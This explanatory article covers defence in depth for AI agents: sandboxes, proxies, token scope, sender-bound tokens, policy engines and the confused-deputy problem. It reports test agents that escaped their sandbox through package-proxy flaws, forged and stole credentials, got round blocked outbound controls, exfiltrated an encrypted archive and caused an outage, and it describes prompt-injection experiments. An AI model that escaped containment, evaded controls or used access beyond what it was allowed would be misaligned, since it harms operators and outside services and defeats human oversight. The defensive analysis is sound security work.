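# Layered restrictions in agent environments: why controls at later services still matter after a sandbox boundary is crossed

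## What a sandbox is, and what lies beyond its boundary

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition by the programmer Simon Willison, under which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. Many agents write and run code, and a careful operator confines that code to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the code can see, change and contact. The edge of the sandbox is a boundary, a point where a control should stop the agent from going further.

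Sandbox boundaries sometimes fail. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their sandbox and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Only some of the restrictions they met on the way held. A later service is a system that an agent can act on only after it has crossed its sandbox boundary, whether the same organisation or another one runs it. How much damage an escaped agent can do depends heavily on what those later services allow.

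### Why agents get a computer

An agent has to run the program it writes to find out whether it works. In the basic loop that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the agent writes code, the sandbox runs it, and the output goes back to the model. Real jobs need more than that. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), which presents an open-source sandbox for coding agents, lists fixing a failing test and upgrading a software library as typical tasks. For these, the agent needs a network connection to install packages and call its model. It usually needs credentials, which are secrets, such as tokens or keys, that prove an identity or a right to a service. It also needs a way to hand back its work.

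All of these can also do harm. Data can leave over the network, an agent that can read a credential can send it anywhere, and the files that come back may include scripts that run automatically before anyone reviews them. An outsider can plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, but Ghosh points out that an agent can also misuse its access without an attacker.

Removing an agent's tools would solve the problem but sacrifice the agent's usefulness. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, separate retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. They find that, in general, the more an agent can act rather than only read, the more tasks it can finish and the more an attacker can exploit. *SideKernel* (2026) reports,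 on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run them directly on their own machines, without a sandbox.

A developer who wants to know how well a model can find and exploit security flaws has to let it try, and learns little about its skill if it declines. OpenAI explains in its 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it ran one such test, ExploitGym, without the production classifiers, the filters that normally keep its models away from high-risk cyber activity. The company uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The tested models also lacked the system prompts and automatic review used in OpenAI's products. Without these layers, containment depended on the sandbox and any controls beyond it.

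### The path of one request

Suppose an agent has to fix a failing test, finds that the test needs a software library that isn't installed, and runs a command to install it. On a company's network, the request for that library may pass through six places, which several teams control.

The first control is the harness, which runs in the agent's own process, while the model normally runs elsewhere. Octopus Deploy, a vendor of deployment software, quotes OpenAI's guidance, which defines the harness as the program around the model that routes its tool calls and handles approvals, and the compute as the place where commands run and files change. The harness can refuse a command or hold it until a person approves, and the developer of the agent product usually decides how. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that once a permitted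 command starts another program, the harness can neither monitor nor control what that program does. NVIDIA's security testers therefore want the operating system to enforce the limits, because it covers every process, however it was started. One of their mandatory rules blocks the agent from writing files outside its workspace.

The next layer is the wall of the sandbox itself, which is either a container or a virtual machine. The two differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, through which every program gets its memory, files and devices. Containers on one machine share that machine's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that a single flaw in it is enough for an escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code inside must also defeat the software that simulates the hardware. "Micro-VMs" such as Firecracker are virtual machines stripped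 down to start fast enough that every job can have its own. Either the platform team or a company that rents out sandboxes runs this layer. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also recommends settings that matter for both containers and virtual machines: no administrator rights inside, a read-only system disk, a fresh sandbox for each session, and no token for the cluster of machines on which the sandbox runs. Without that token, code in the sandbox has no identity to present to the software that manages the cluster.

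The sandbox runs on a host, a machine maintained by an infrastructure team or cloud provider. The host controls which connections the sandbox has. In Ghosh's design, the virtual machine has no network card, and every outgoing connection passes through a proxy on the host. The proxy blocks internal addresses even if they are on the list of approved sites, and it holds a connection to an unlisted site for up to two minutes while waiting for a person to approve it. Real keys also stay on the host, and the proxy adds a key to a request only if the request is going to the site that key is meant for. The design assumes that the host is trustworthy, which is no longer true once an agent has taken it over.

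The request passes from the host into the organisation's internal network. The usual control here is egress control, a restriction on outgoing network connections that a network or security team normally manages. Egress control affects the agent's reach, which is the set of systems to which it can send a request, directly or through another system. OpenAI's research environment controlled the network boundary separately from the container, with rules that varied by workload, so some tasks had no internet access and others had limited browsing or package installation. An agent that got out of its container would still be subject to the network rules. Engineers call this defence in depth, the use of several controls so that the failure of one does not by itself allow harm. It works only if the controls do not fail together. If the egress filter runs on the host, an agent that takes over the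 host may be able to switch off the filter too. That would be a common-cause failure, in which two or more layers fail through one shared weakness.

The install command now arrives at a package proxy, an internal service that fetches software packages from the internet for machines that have no internet access. OpenAI used one built on JFrog's Artifactory to reduce direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable. The controls at this point are the proxy's accounts, the sources it may fetch from, and the kinds of request it accepts. An internal platform team typically runs the proxy on third-party software. Because the proxy needs a route to the internet, it gives the sandboxed code transitive reach, which is reach gained by using or taking over a system that can itself contact others. In normal use that reach is limited to a named package from an approved source, but an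 agent that takes over the proxy can reach everything the proxy can. Ghosh concedes that even in normal use, an approved site that fetches things on its caller's behalf can pass data from the workspace to other systems.

If sandboxed code is meant to use a package proxy, that proxy is part of the boundary. A private database that the agent can reach only by first taking control of the proxy is a later service. The same machine can be part of the boundary for one workload and a later service for another, depending on what each had permission to use. A map of the environment therefore has to show the intended routes so that people can tell what counts as an escape.

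The path ends at an outside service, here the public registry that holds the library. Another organisation runs the registry and sets the rules on who may download, publish or delete. The agent's operator has no say in those rules and often cannot check them. At the registry, the request appears to come from the proxy or from whichever account the credential belongs to, and it need not show that an AI agent sent it or that the agent was supposed to be in a sandbox.

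### Reach, authority and consequence

Reaching a service does not guarantee access to what it holds. A service that protects its contents makes two checks. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Saltzer and Schroeder define the two terms separately in the glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They also define a permission as a particular form of access, with reading and writing as separate permissions.

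Authority is what the systems within an agent's reach will let it do, given the identity and credentials it presents. Much of it depends on scope, the actions and resources for which a credential is valid. A consequence is the change or disclosure that results when a system carries out the agent's request.

Take an agent that can contact a company's file service and holds a read-only token for one folder of reports. It asks to delete a report. The request arrives, so the service is within reach. The token is genuine, so authentication succeeds. Deletion is outside the token's scope, so authorisation fails and the report stays where it is. Small changes to the situation alter the result:

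| Situation | Reach | Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network route to the file service | No | None in practice: the agent cannot present its token | None |
| A route, but no token | Yes | None, provided the service demands a credential | None |
| A route and the read-only token; the agent asks to delete a report | Yes | Does not cover the request | None |
| A route and the read-only token; the agent asks to read a report | Yes | Covers the request | Disclosure |
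| A route and a second token, with write scope, that the agent found in a file | Yes | Covers deletion | The report is gone |

A read-only token still permits disclosure, which can be serious. If one of the reports contains another password, reading it gives the agent more authority elsewhere. The last case in the table shows a limit of authentication. Many tokens work for whoever presents them, and the service has no direct way to distinguish the rightful holder from an agent that found the token. The second row has an exception too. If a service requires no credential, or accepts any request from inside the company network, an agent that can reach the service also has authority to use it.

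### Where these ideas come from

Computer scientists worked on most of this half a century before language models ran code. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program passes the data to no one but the customer. Lampson listed leaks through shared files, the bill for the program's services, and the program's effect on the machine's load. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of these leaks, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", since even a harmless-looking request to the operating system can carry information out. Lampson replaced it with a rule of transitivity, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. A package proxy is one such called program, so its operator must either have good grounds to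 trust it, even allowing for its flaws, or limit what it can contact.

Lampson asked only about leaks of data, a narrower question than the one agents raise. He left aside unauthorised changes, which he thought people already knew how to prevent well enough. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder were less confident. Penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could gain unauthorised access, and nobody knew a complete method for building a large system without flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder instead offered design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious, and described these as warnings rather than absolute rules.

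Least privilege is the best known of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. Each component gets only the permissions its task needs, which limits what was later called the blast radius, meaning everything open to harm if someone takes over that component. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, even if an earlier request passed. Fail-safe defaults mean that access is denied unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this default because an error in a list of permissions tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to admit someone who should not get in, and may go unnoticed for a long time. Least common mechanism is less famous but applies directly to package proxies. Designers should have users share as little as possible, because the more users share a component,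 the more paths it may open between them.

The zero-trust approach applies the same thinking to networks. Many organisations used to guard the perimeter of their network and give authenticated users broad access inside it. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that an attacker who breaches such a perimeter can then move about unhindered. Its alternative starts from the statement that "Network location alone does not imply trust." Each service grants access for one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs, and permission to use one resource does not carry over to another. NIST compares the trusted area behind a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed security counts as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource it protects and makes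 the trusted area as small as possible.

A sandboxed agent's request from the internal network should therefore have to meet the same requirements at the file service as a request from anywhere else. An organisation can apply this rule to its own package proxy, databases and clusters, and can agree on it with partners. NIST does not extend its principles to anonymous public services, which include many of the outside services that an escaped agent can contact.

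## Why an escape need not lead to harm: the argument for restrictions at the service

Under zero trust, a service checks each request on its merits, wherever on the network it came from. For AI agents, the case for doing this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Sooner or later, some boundary around an agent will fail.
2. An agent that leaves its sandbox gains reach, but the escape does not by itself give it authority.
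3. Most harm happens only when a later service carries out the agent's request.
4. That service can judge the request without trusting the agent or its sandbox.
5. Restrictions at the service therefore limit the harm that an escaped agent can do.

The conclusion is only that such restrictions reduce harm, so a defender can accept it and still put substantial resources into the sandbox. Each premise has exceptions, though, and the protection a defender gets depends on them.

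### Whether a boundary will fail

Nobody can show that every sandbox will fail, and the evidence on how hard it is to escape one shifted quickly during 2026. SandboxEscapeBench, a test by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, puts a model with a command line inside a container and asks it to fetch a protected file from the host. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reported in March that leading models escaped when the container had too many privileges or could write to the host's files. They did better with a larger budget for each attempt but did not solve the kernel-level scenarios. Every successful escape relied on a known misconfiguration or a published flaw, partly because the researchers built the test's 18 scenarios around known weaknesses. Even so, an operator with patched software and careful settings had some reason for confidence that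 spring.

OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unreported flaws in the package proxy. Two of the company's researchers dated the first such exploit to 26 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 6 July OpenAI brought a rebuilt proxy online and blocked the routes it knew the agents had misused. Two days later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

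A designer can accept the premise without being certain of failure if failure is likely or damaging enough to plan for. OpenAI has since announced a new design for its research systems, based on the assumption that any single workload, service or machine could be taken over.

### Reach without authority

An escaped agent without a token cannot use a service that requires one. But the escape may put credentials within the agent's reach. A host machine may store keys, and people publish tokens on the web by mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used both found and forged credentials. Some services require no credentials. One application that the agents took over, which a customer had deployed on the cloud platform Modal, accepted requests without authentication.

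According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), operators usually weigh each entry on an allowlist, the list of destinations that a sandbox may contact, by the data that could leave through it, and overlook what else the agent may be able to reach through it. An agent that takes over a proxy can gain authority as well as reach, because it can use whatever credentials the proxy holds.

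So the premise is more accurate about the moment of escape than about the hours after it. At first the agent can only send requests to more places, but it can then use those places to look for authority. The authority it finds may still be narrow. One OpenAI agent obtained a temporary credential belonging to a single Hugging Face machine. The credential let the agent read details of that machine and its workload, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

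### Harm that needs no later service

Deleting a company's reports, paying a false invoice and publishing a tampered package all require some system to carry out a request, but damaging the breached system itself does not. OpenAI's package proxy went down on 4 July 2026 because of the agents' activity. OpenAI's technical report attributes the outage to the volume of that activity, while Cybersecurity Dive (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI staff, attributes it to configuration changes the agents had made. On either account, the harm was to the system the agents had broken into, and restrictions at other services could not have prevented it. Cleaning up also takes a lot of work. After the agents' later activity inside its own network, OpenAI had to start rebuilding a whole cluster, a database and storage systems.

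Another exception is data the agent already holds. If the sandbox contains private files, an escaped agent needs only somewhere to put them. The receiving site gets an ordinary upload request, which it has little reason to refuse. During the July incident, one workload downloaded a private archive of 16 megabytes, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. A check of the contents on arrival would have found only unreadable data.

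This is Lampson's confinement problem, and the service that receives the data is the wrong place to solve it. Egress control and keeping the data out of the sandbox can both help. A service that holds private data can also act earlier, by refusing to release it to an agent whose task does not need it.

### An experiment on the service's decision

A service that doesn't trust the agent must judge each request using only the request itself and the credential. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested services of this kind with agents exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a summary of a file, but text that the assistant retrieves tells it to delete the file, and the model sends a deletion request. Although the model has followed the attacker's instruction, the file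 is deleted only if the service carries out the request.

Hagverdiyev gives these two events separate symbols. A request q consists of an action, a resource and any further details, and each task t has a list of permitted pairs of action and resource. C, for compromise, is 1 if the model chose a request outside its task's list, and 0 otherwise. H, for harmful execution, also depends on the authorisation policy p. If E is 1 when the service executes the request under that policy, and 0 when it does not, then:

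H(q, p, t) = C(q, t) × E(q, p)

The policy appears only in E, so a stricter policy can reduce H to zero without making the model less likely to choose a bad request.

A fair comparison of policies has to deal with chance, because a model given the same prompt twice may choose different actions. If each policy gets its own run, one may face a deletion and another a harmless read, and the difference in outcomes is then partly luck. Hagverdiyev's method, paired replay, holds the request fixed. The model receives a task, fetches some content and reads the planted instruction. The testbed records the model's next request and freezes it. It then submits that identical request under four policies, and resets the service to the same state before each one:

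- **Broad token:** a genuine, signed token for the task, with no limit on actions or resources.
- **Scoped token:** the same, with the permitted actions and resources written into it.
- **Sender-bound token:** a scoped token that works only with proof that the sender holds a certain private key, so that a thief who has just the token cannot use it.
- **External policy check:** the service passes the request and the token's contents to a separate program, Open Policy Agent, and refuses if no valid decision comes back.

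The main experiment used 128 hand-written scenarios, split evenly across file, calendar, mail and payment tools. Each planted instruction aimed to destroy something, disclose something, cause an effect outside the system, or widen the agent's authority. Each of five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ran every scenario ten times on local hardware. After discarding malformed answers and a few runs that never reached the planted text, Hagverdiyev had 6,374 valid decisions.

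| Model | Valid decisions | Out-of-scope requests (C = 1) | Executed under the broad token (H = 1) | Share of valid decisions | Executed under any scoped policy | Safe next step after refusal (scoped token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 | 595 of 636 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 | 484 of 522 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 | 491 of 629 |
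| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 | 83 of 154 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 | 113 of 113 |

The models made 2,054 out-of-scope requests in total. The service executed 1,649 of them under the broad token and none under the three scoped policies. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, in one case because the model had named a calendar that did not exist. Hagverdiyev does not count these 405 as successes for scoping.

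The zeros follow from the definitions. A request counts as out of scope if it is missing from the task's list, and the scoped policies refuse any request missing from that list. Any correct implementation therefore has to score zero, and Hagverdiyev presents the result as expected. For the same reason, the scoped policies let through all 2,463 permitted requests. The count for the broad token is more informative because it shows how often the lack of a scope check turned a bad decision into a harmful act.

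Pairing the policies on the same requests brought no statistical gain, because the outcome under a scoped token was always zero. The variance of the difference between the broad and scoped outcomes therefore equaled the variance of the broad outcome, with or without pairing. The main experiment also could not show any benefit from binding a token to its sender or moving the decision to a separate program, since scope alone had already reduced harmful executions to zero. In a separate set of eight checks, the sender-bound version behaved as intended every time, including when someone presented a stolen token without its key.

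After each refusal, the model got one more decision. The last column of the table gives the percentage of cases in which it then either made a permitted request that succeeded or stopped using tools. This ranged from 54% for Mistral to 100% for Qwen3, and the figures for the other two scoped policies were similar. None of these second decisions led to a harmful execution. Hagverdiyev did not check whether the user ended up with a correct answer, so the experiment does not measure how much useful work the model can still do after a refusal.

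The checks take little time. Depending on the model, the median request took 2.00 to 2.10 milliseconds with the broad token, 1.85 to 2.03 with the scoped token, and 1.31 to 1.76 with the sender-bound token. The external policy check took 14.41 to 24.42 milliseconds. These figures come from a single machine and are not a ranking of the methods. The sender-bound version, for example, checks scope before it verifies the sender's proof, so it can reject an out-of-scope request without doing the slower step.

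Hagverdiyev also ran a smaller trial in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and office work while an attacker tries to mislead them. One model, Llama 3.2 3B, attempted six tasks. AgentDojo's scoring flagged a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with a broad policy and in none of 24 with a scoped one. The agent completed the user's task in 5 of the broad-policy runs and 6 of the scoped runs, so scoping did not visibly reduce its usefulness, but it rarely completed the task under either policy. In about a third of the runs with planted instructions, the agent never read them. The result agrees with the main experiment but adds only a little evidence.

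### From a misled agent to an escaped one

Hagverdiyev's work is a single-author preprint, and the agents in it never leave a sandbox, but the logic of the refusal also applies after an escape. Comparing a request with a token's scope works the same way whether an attacker misled the model or the model was trying to cheat on a test, and whether or not the request came from inside the sandbox.

Other parts of the experiment apply less well outside the laboratory. Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task by hand and put exactly those into the scoped tokens. In practice, someone has to write a list that covers everything a task needs and little else, and the experiment does not measure how difficult that is. An escaped agent may also present a token that was never meant for it, such as one a stranger left on a public website. That token's scope suits the stranger's work, so the agent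 can make a request that is outside its own task but within the token's scope. In Hagverdiyev's terms, C and H are then both 1, even though every check at the service worked as designed.

The experiment also assumes that nobody can forge a token and that the service works as intended. OpenAI's agents broke the equivalent of both assumptions in June 2026, when they presented a forged token to the package proxy and a flaw in the proxy caused it to issue them a valid administrator token. A scope check is software, so an agent that is good at finding flaws can attack it like any other program.

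The models also differ in persistence. The small models had one further decision after a refusal and usually moved on. OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the machine beneath its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got around them through the package proxy. The figures for recovery after a refusal are therefore a poor guide to what a capable, determined agent would do.

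Hagverdiyev also tested two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. After reading planted text, neither made an out-of-scope request, in 253 valid decisions for Luna and 234 for Muse Spark. The authorisation checks therefore had nothing to refuse and remain untested for those models. The planted instructions were also simple, and Hagverdiyev did not try stronger attacks.

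Fixed permissions have their own weakness because they ignore what has already happened. In an early pilot, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice, and each payment was within scope. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a broader objection from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who faults OpenAI for relying on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test. A long task can create new risks as the agent acquires new capabilities, and Alabi thinks each such change should prompt the operator to reassess which tools the agent may use and whether the task should continue. This is sound advice for whoever runs the agent, but an outside service usually sees only single requests and may be unable to tell that an agent has just become more capable.

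### OpenAI's remark, and the case for a better sandbox

OpenAI's staff drew a conclusion similar to this argument's from the July incident. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that agents are still limited by "the privileges they can obtain" and by the systems they can contact. He also said that least privilege, zero-trust principles and network segmentation matter as much as ever. Dalton gave the talk with Eric Wallace of OpenAI's alignment team, and *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (noze, 2026) dates it to 5 August. Cybersecurity Dive reported the talk, and GitLab relayed the remark about agents' limits as OpenAI's observation on 12 August 2026.

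GitLab infers from Dalton's claim that "existing controls still work". But Dalton's claim was that the principle is still vital, and that claim does not cover whether current controls put it into practice well enough. In the same talk, Dalton said that many OpenAI teams were dropping other work to improve detection and prevention. OpenAI's technical report, published after the talk, repeats that the old fundamentals still matter and warns against treating any single control as fully robust.

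The remark is useful advice only if defenders can keep down the privileges that an agent is able to "obtain", which grow with each stray token and each flaw in a service's checks. Taken literally, it is close to a truism, since no agent can do more than its reach and authority allow.

In TechRadar's opinion piece *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, says he or she thinks the escape is a distraction. The executive argues that many sandboxes are easy to leave because they are badly built, and that the July incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. A security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* also blames inadequate containment, and notes that the testers had deliberately relaxed some of the normal controls.

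The Coder executive defines a proper sandbox using the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring scheme published in March 2026. It covers seven layers: isolation of the computing environment, resource limits, files, network, credentials, actions and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, where the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox. From public information, the executive gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2, meaning software enforced it but an operator could reconfigure it. Credentials and actions get 0 or 1. The executive admits that OpenAI had disclosed too little to score the environment properly.

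This disagreement is partly about words. The taxonomy counts limits on credentials and actions as parts of the sandbox, so a sandbox that scores well on it already restricts authority as well as reach. The executive also has a point. If a task needs no network, a sandbox without a network connection is simple and strong, and restrictions at distant services matter much less. But many tasks need packages or web pages. Even Ghosh's virtual machine without a network card sends its requests out through a proxy on the host, and that proxy may have flaws.

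A better sandbox also cannot control what other organisations accept. The executive bases the low score for credentials on the stolen ones that the agents used against Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, an agent found 14 of these in a public dataset, where no setting in OpenAI's sandbox could have protected them. Only their owners or Hugging Face could have narrowed their scope or cancelled them. The package-proxy credential that OpenAI shared among many workloads would be a fairer reason for a low score.

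According to the article itself, none of the seven layers in the taxonomy covers what to do after containment fails, such as shutting the agent down or automatically replacing its credentials. The executive places the Hugging Face incident in that period.

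## What a service can restrict, and when each restriction holds

After an agent escapes its sandbox, the owner of a later service still decides what that service will accept. The owner can require a credential, limit what each credential covers, slow callers down, hold some requests until a person approves them, and cut a caller off. Each restriction stops only some requests, and which ones it stops often depends on what else the agent has obtained.

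### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

A restriction enforced in software holds whatever the model decides, while an instruction such as "do not change the production database" works only as long as the model follows it. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025 to find their weaknesses. In one product, the testers asked for code that would give an outside machine control of the agent's container. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The product also had a debugging feature that ran a user's code without involving the model, so a more cautious model could not have blocked code run that way.

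NIST takes the same view in the ten design principles for agent identity it published in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles separate an agent's permissions from its decisions about what to attempt, and NIST warns that "guardrails alone are insufficient."

Rules in code can also fail. The other product that Eykholt and colleagues tested compared each command with lists of approved and banned text. Some approved commands had lesser-known features that could start other programs, so the filter let through the kind of action it was supposed to block.

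Whether a restriction holds also depends on where its check runs. Progent (Shi et al., 2025) lets a developer write rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and it checks every call against them. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses two models. One turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted content, and the other reads the untrusted content but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before each tool call. Both systems enforce their rules in code around the agent. An agent that has escaped and sends its requests by another route bypasses those checks, but a check at the service still applies.

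### Authentication and scope

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data, shows how a service can check credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange between a client, which is the program that makes requests for the agent, and a server, which offers the tool:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the status code 401 and tells the client where to get a token. It should also name the scope required, such as permission to read files.
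2. The client asks an authorisation server for a token and names the one server on which it intends to use it.
3. The user approves the request, if approval is necessary, and the authorisation server issues the token.
4. The client attaches the token to every request it sends.
5. The server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, and is meant for this server. If any of these checks fails, the server refuses the request.
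6. The server compares the token's scope with the request. If the token covers reading and the request is to write, the server should refuse with a different code, 403, and name the missing scope.

The server repeats its checks on every request, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires.

Authentication stops an agent without a credential only if the service requires one, and MCP makes authorisation optional. Authentication does not stop an agent that has found someone else's token or can forge one. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Because the key was real, checking the signature could not reveal the forgery.

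Restrictions also depend on whose identity the credential proves. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that in August 2026, NIST warned against letting agents use their users' credentials because this makes it hard to tell who carried out an action. If an agent has its own identity, a service can give it fewer rights than the user has and can cut it off without locking the user out.

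Scope limits what a valid token can do, but it does not protect against harm within those limits. Scope is also hard to set in advance. In NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, but they leave the question open.

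Under MCP, a client starts with a narrow scope and widens it on request. When a server refuses a request for lack of scope, a client acting for a user should ask for a new token that covers both the missing permission and its earlier ones, so permissions can accumulate over a long task. The server's refusal protects the service only if the user or the authorisation server is prepared to refuse the new token. If approval is automatic, the server's refusal only delays the agent by a few steps.

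Restricting a token to its intended service, known as its audience, stops an agent from using a calendar token to open a code store. MCP servers must reject tokens meant for any other service, but the authorisation server also has to support audience restriction. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) note in the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that many deployments have found audience restriction too cumbersome. They consider it simpler and more robust to tie each token to its sender.

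### Tokens that expire and tokens tied to a key

A short-lived token includes an expiry time, after which the service refuses it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short lifetimes to reduce the damage from leaks. Short lifetimes work well against an agent that searches old logs and configuration files, where credentials can remain in plain text, according to @IT.

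Expiry does much less against an agent that finds a fresh token, because a program that can send several requests a second can do a lot in an hour. It also fails if the agent can renew its access. An agent that finds a refresh token, a credential that clients exchange for new access tokens, may keep its access long after the first token expires. Refresh tokens are useful for long tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, notes that agents' tasks may run for long periods and need additional privileges along the way, and the protocol's July 2026 revision explains how clients can request refresh tokens. MCP requires authorisation servers to regularly replace refresh tokens issued to clients that have no credentials of their own.

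DPoP, the standard by Fett and colleagues, deals with stolen tokens differently, by requiring the client to hold a pair of cryptographic keys. The client keeps the private key and signs messages with it, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. When the client asks for a token, it proves that it holds the private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. The client must then attach a newly signed proof to every request. The proof covers the request's type and destination address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature, confirms that the key is the one tied to the token, and refuses the request if any detail does not match.

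An agent that finds such a token in a public dataset cannot use it, because the private key is not in the dataset. But Fett and colleagues warn that DPoP's security is no longer guaranteed once an adversary can run code where the client runs. Even if special hardware prevents anyone from copying the key, the adversary can have the hardware sign new proofs as long as the client is online. The adversary can also create proofs with future dates and take them elsewhere to use later, unless the service requires each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied.

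DPoP's protection against an escaped agent therefore depends on where the key is. DPoP does not stop an agent that takes over a host holding both the token and the key. It also does not limit what an agent does with a token legitimately issued to it. The signed proof does not cover the request body, so a valid proof does not show that the contents are acceptable.

### A policy check on each call

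A fixed list of scopes cannot express a rule such as "publish a release only if the tests passed and no other release went out today". To apply such a rule, a service can consult a separate program called a policy engine. The service pauses the request and sends the engine the caller's identity, the action, the resource and any relevant facts. The engine checks these against its written policy and returns a decision, which the service enforces. Open Policy Agent, the engine in Hagverdiyev's experiment, works this way. In Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, each rule permits or forbids some combination of caller, action and resource. Cedar refuses a request unless at least one rule permits it and none forbids it, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

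A policy engine can use information that a token does not contain. An engine with access to the payment history could have refused the duplicate payment in Hagverdiyev's pilot. Booth and colleagues are also considering the Next Generation Access Control standard, partly because its policies can change in response to events. Such policies would help with reassessment during long tasks, which Alabi calls for.

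The check gives no protection if the service has a route that bypasses it, such as an old administration page, or if the service allows requests when a broken engine doesn't respond. It also fails if the agent can edit the policy or supply false facts. A less obvious failure occurs when the engine applies the policy correctly but to the wrong caller.

### The confused deputy

A service often acts on behalf of a caller, as when a build server fetches code for a developer or a package proxy downloads a library for a sandbox. The service usually has more authority than the caller, and the caller can sometimes get the service to use that authority on the caller's behalf. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), following an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

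Tymshare gave its compiler permission to write files in the compiler's home directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory and which the user had no right to change. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

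Hardy explains why the obvious repairs did not work. The compiler could not refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send their output there. A ban on naming the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update it for each new one. Tymshare then let programs specify whether they were using their own authority or the user's. This helped with the compiler, but some programs turned out to need more than two kinds of authority.

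Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives the right to use it. A user who wants output written to a file hands the compiler a capability for that file. The user has no capability for the billing file, so cannot hand one over. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

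The same problem can defeat a policy engine. In a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Karp describes a service that authenticates its user and then reads a file for that user. When the service requests the file, the policy engine often receives only the service's own credential. The service therefore needs permission to read any file a user might name, which violates least privilege. The engine correctly allows the service to read the file, but nothing has checked whether the user may read it.

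A service therefore has to check the original caller's rights, even when other services pass the request on. Suppose an escaped agent asks a build server for a private repository, and the build server forwards the request to the code store. The code store should check whether the agent's own workload may read that repository. If it checks only the build server's rights, the agent can read everything that the build server can.

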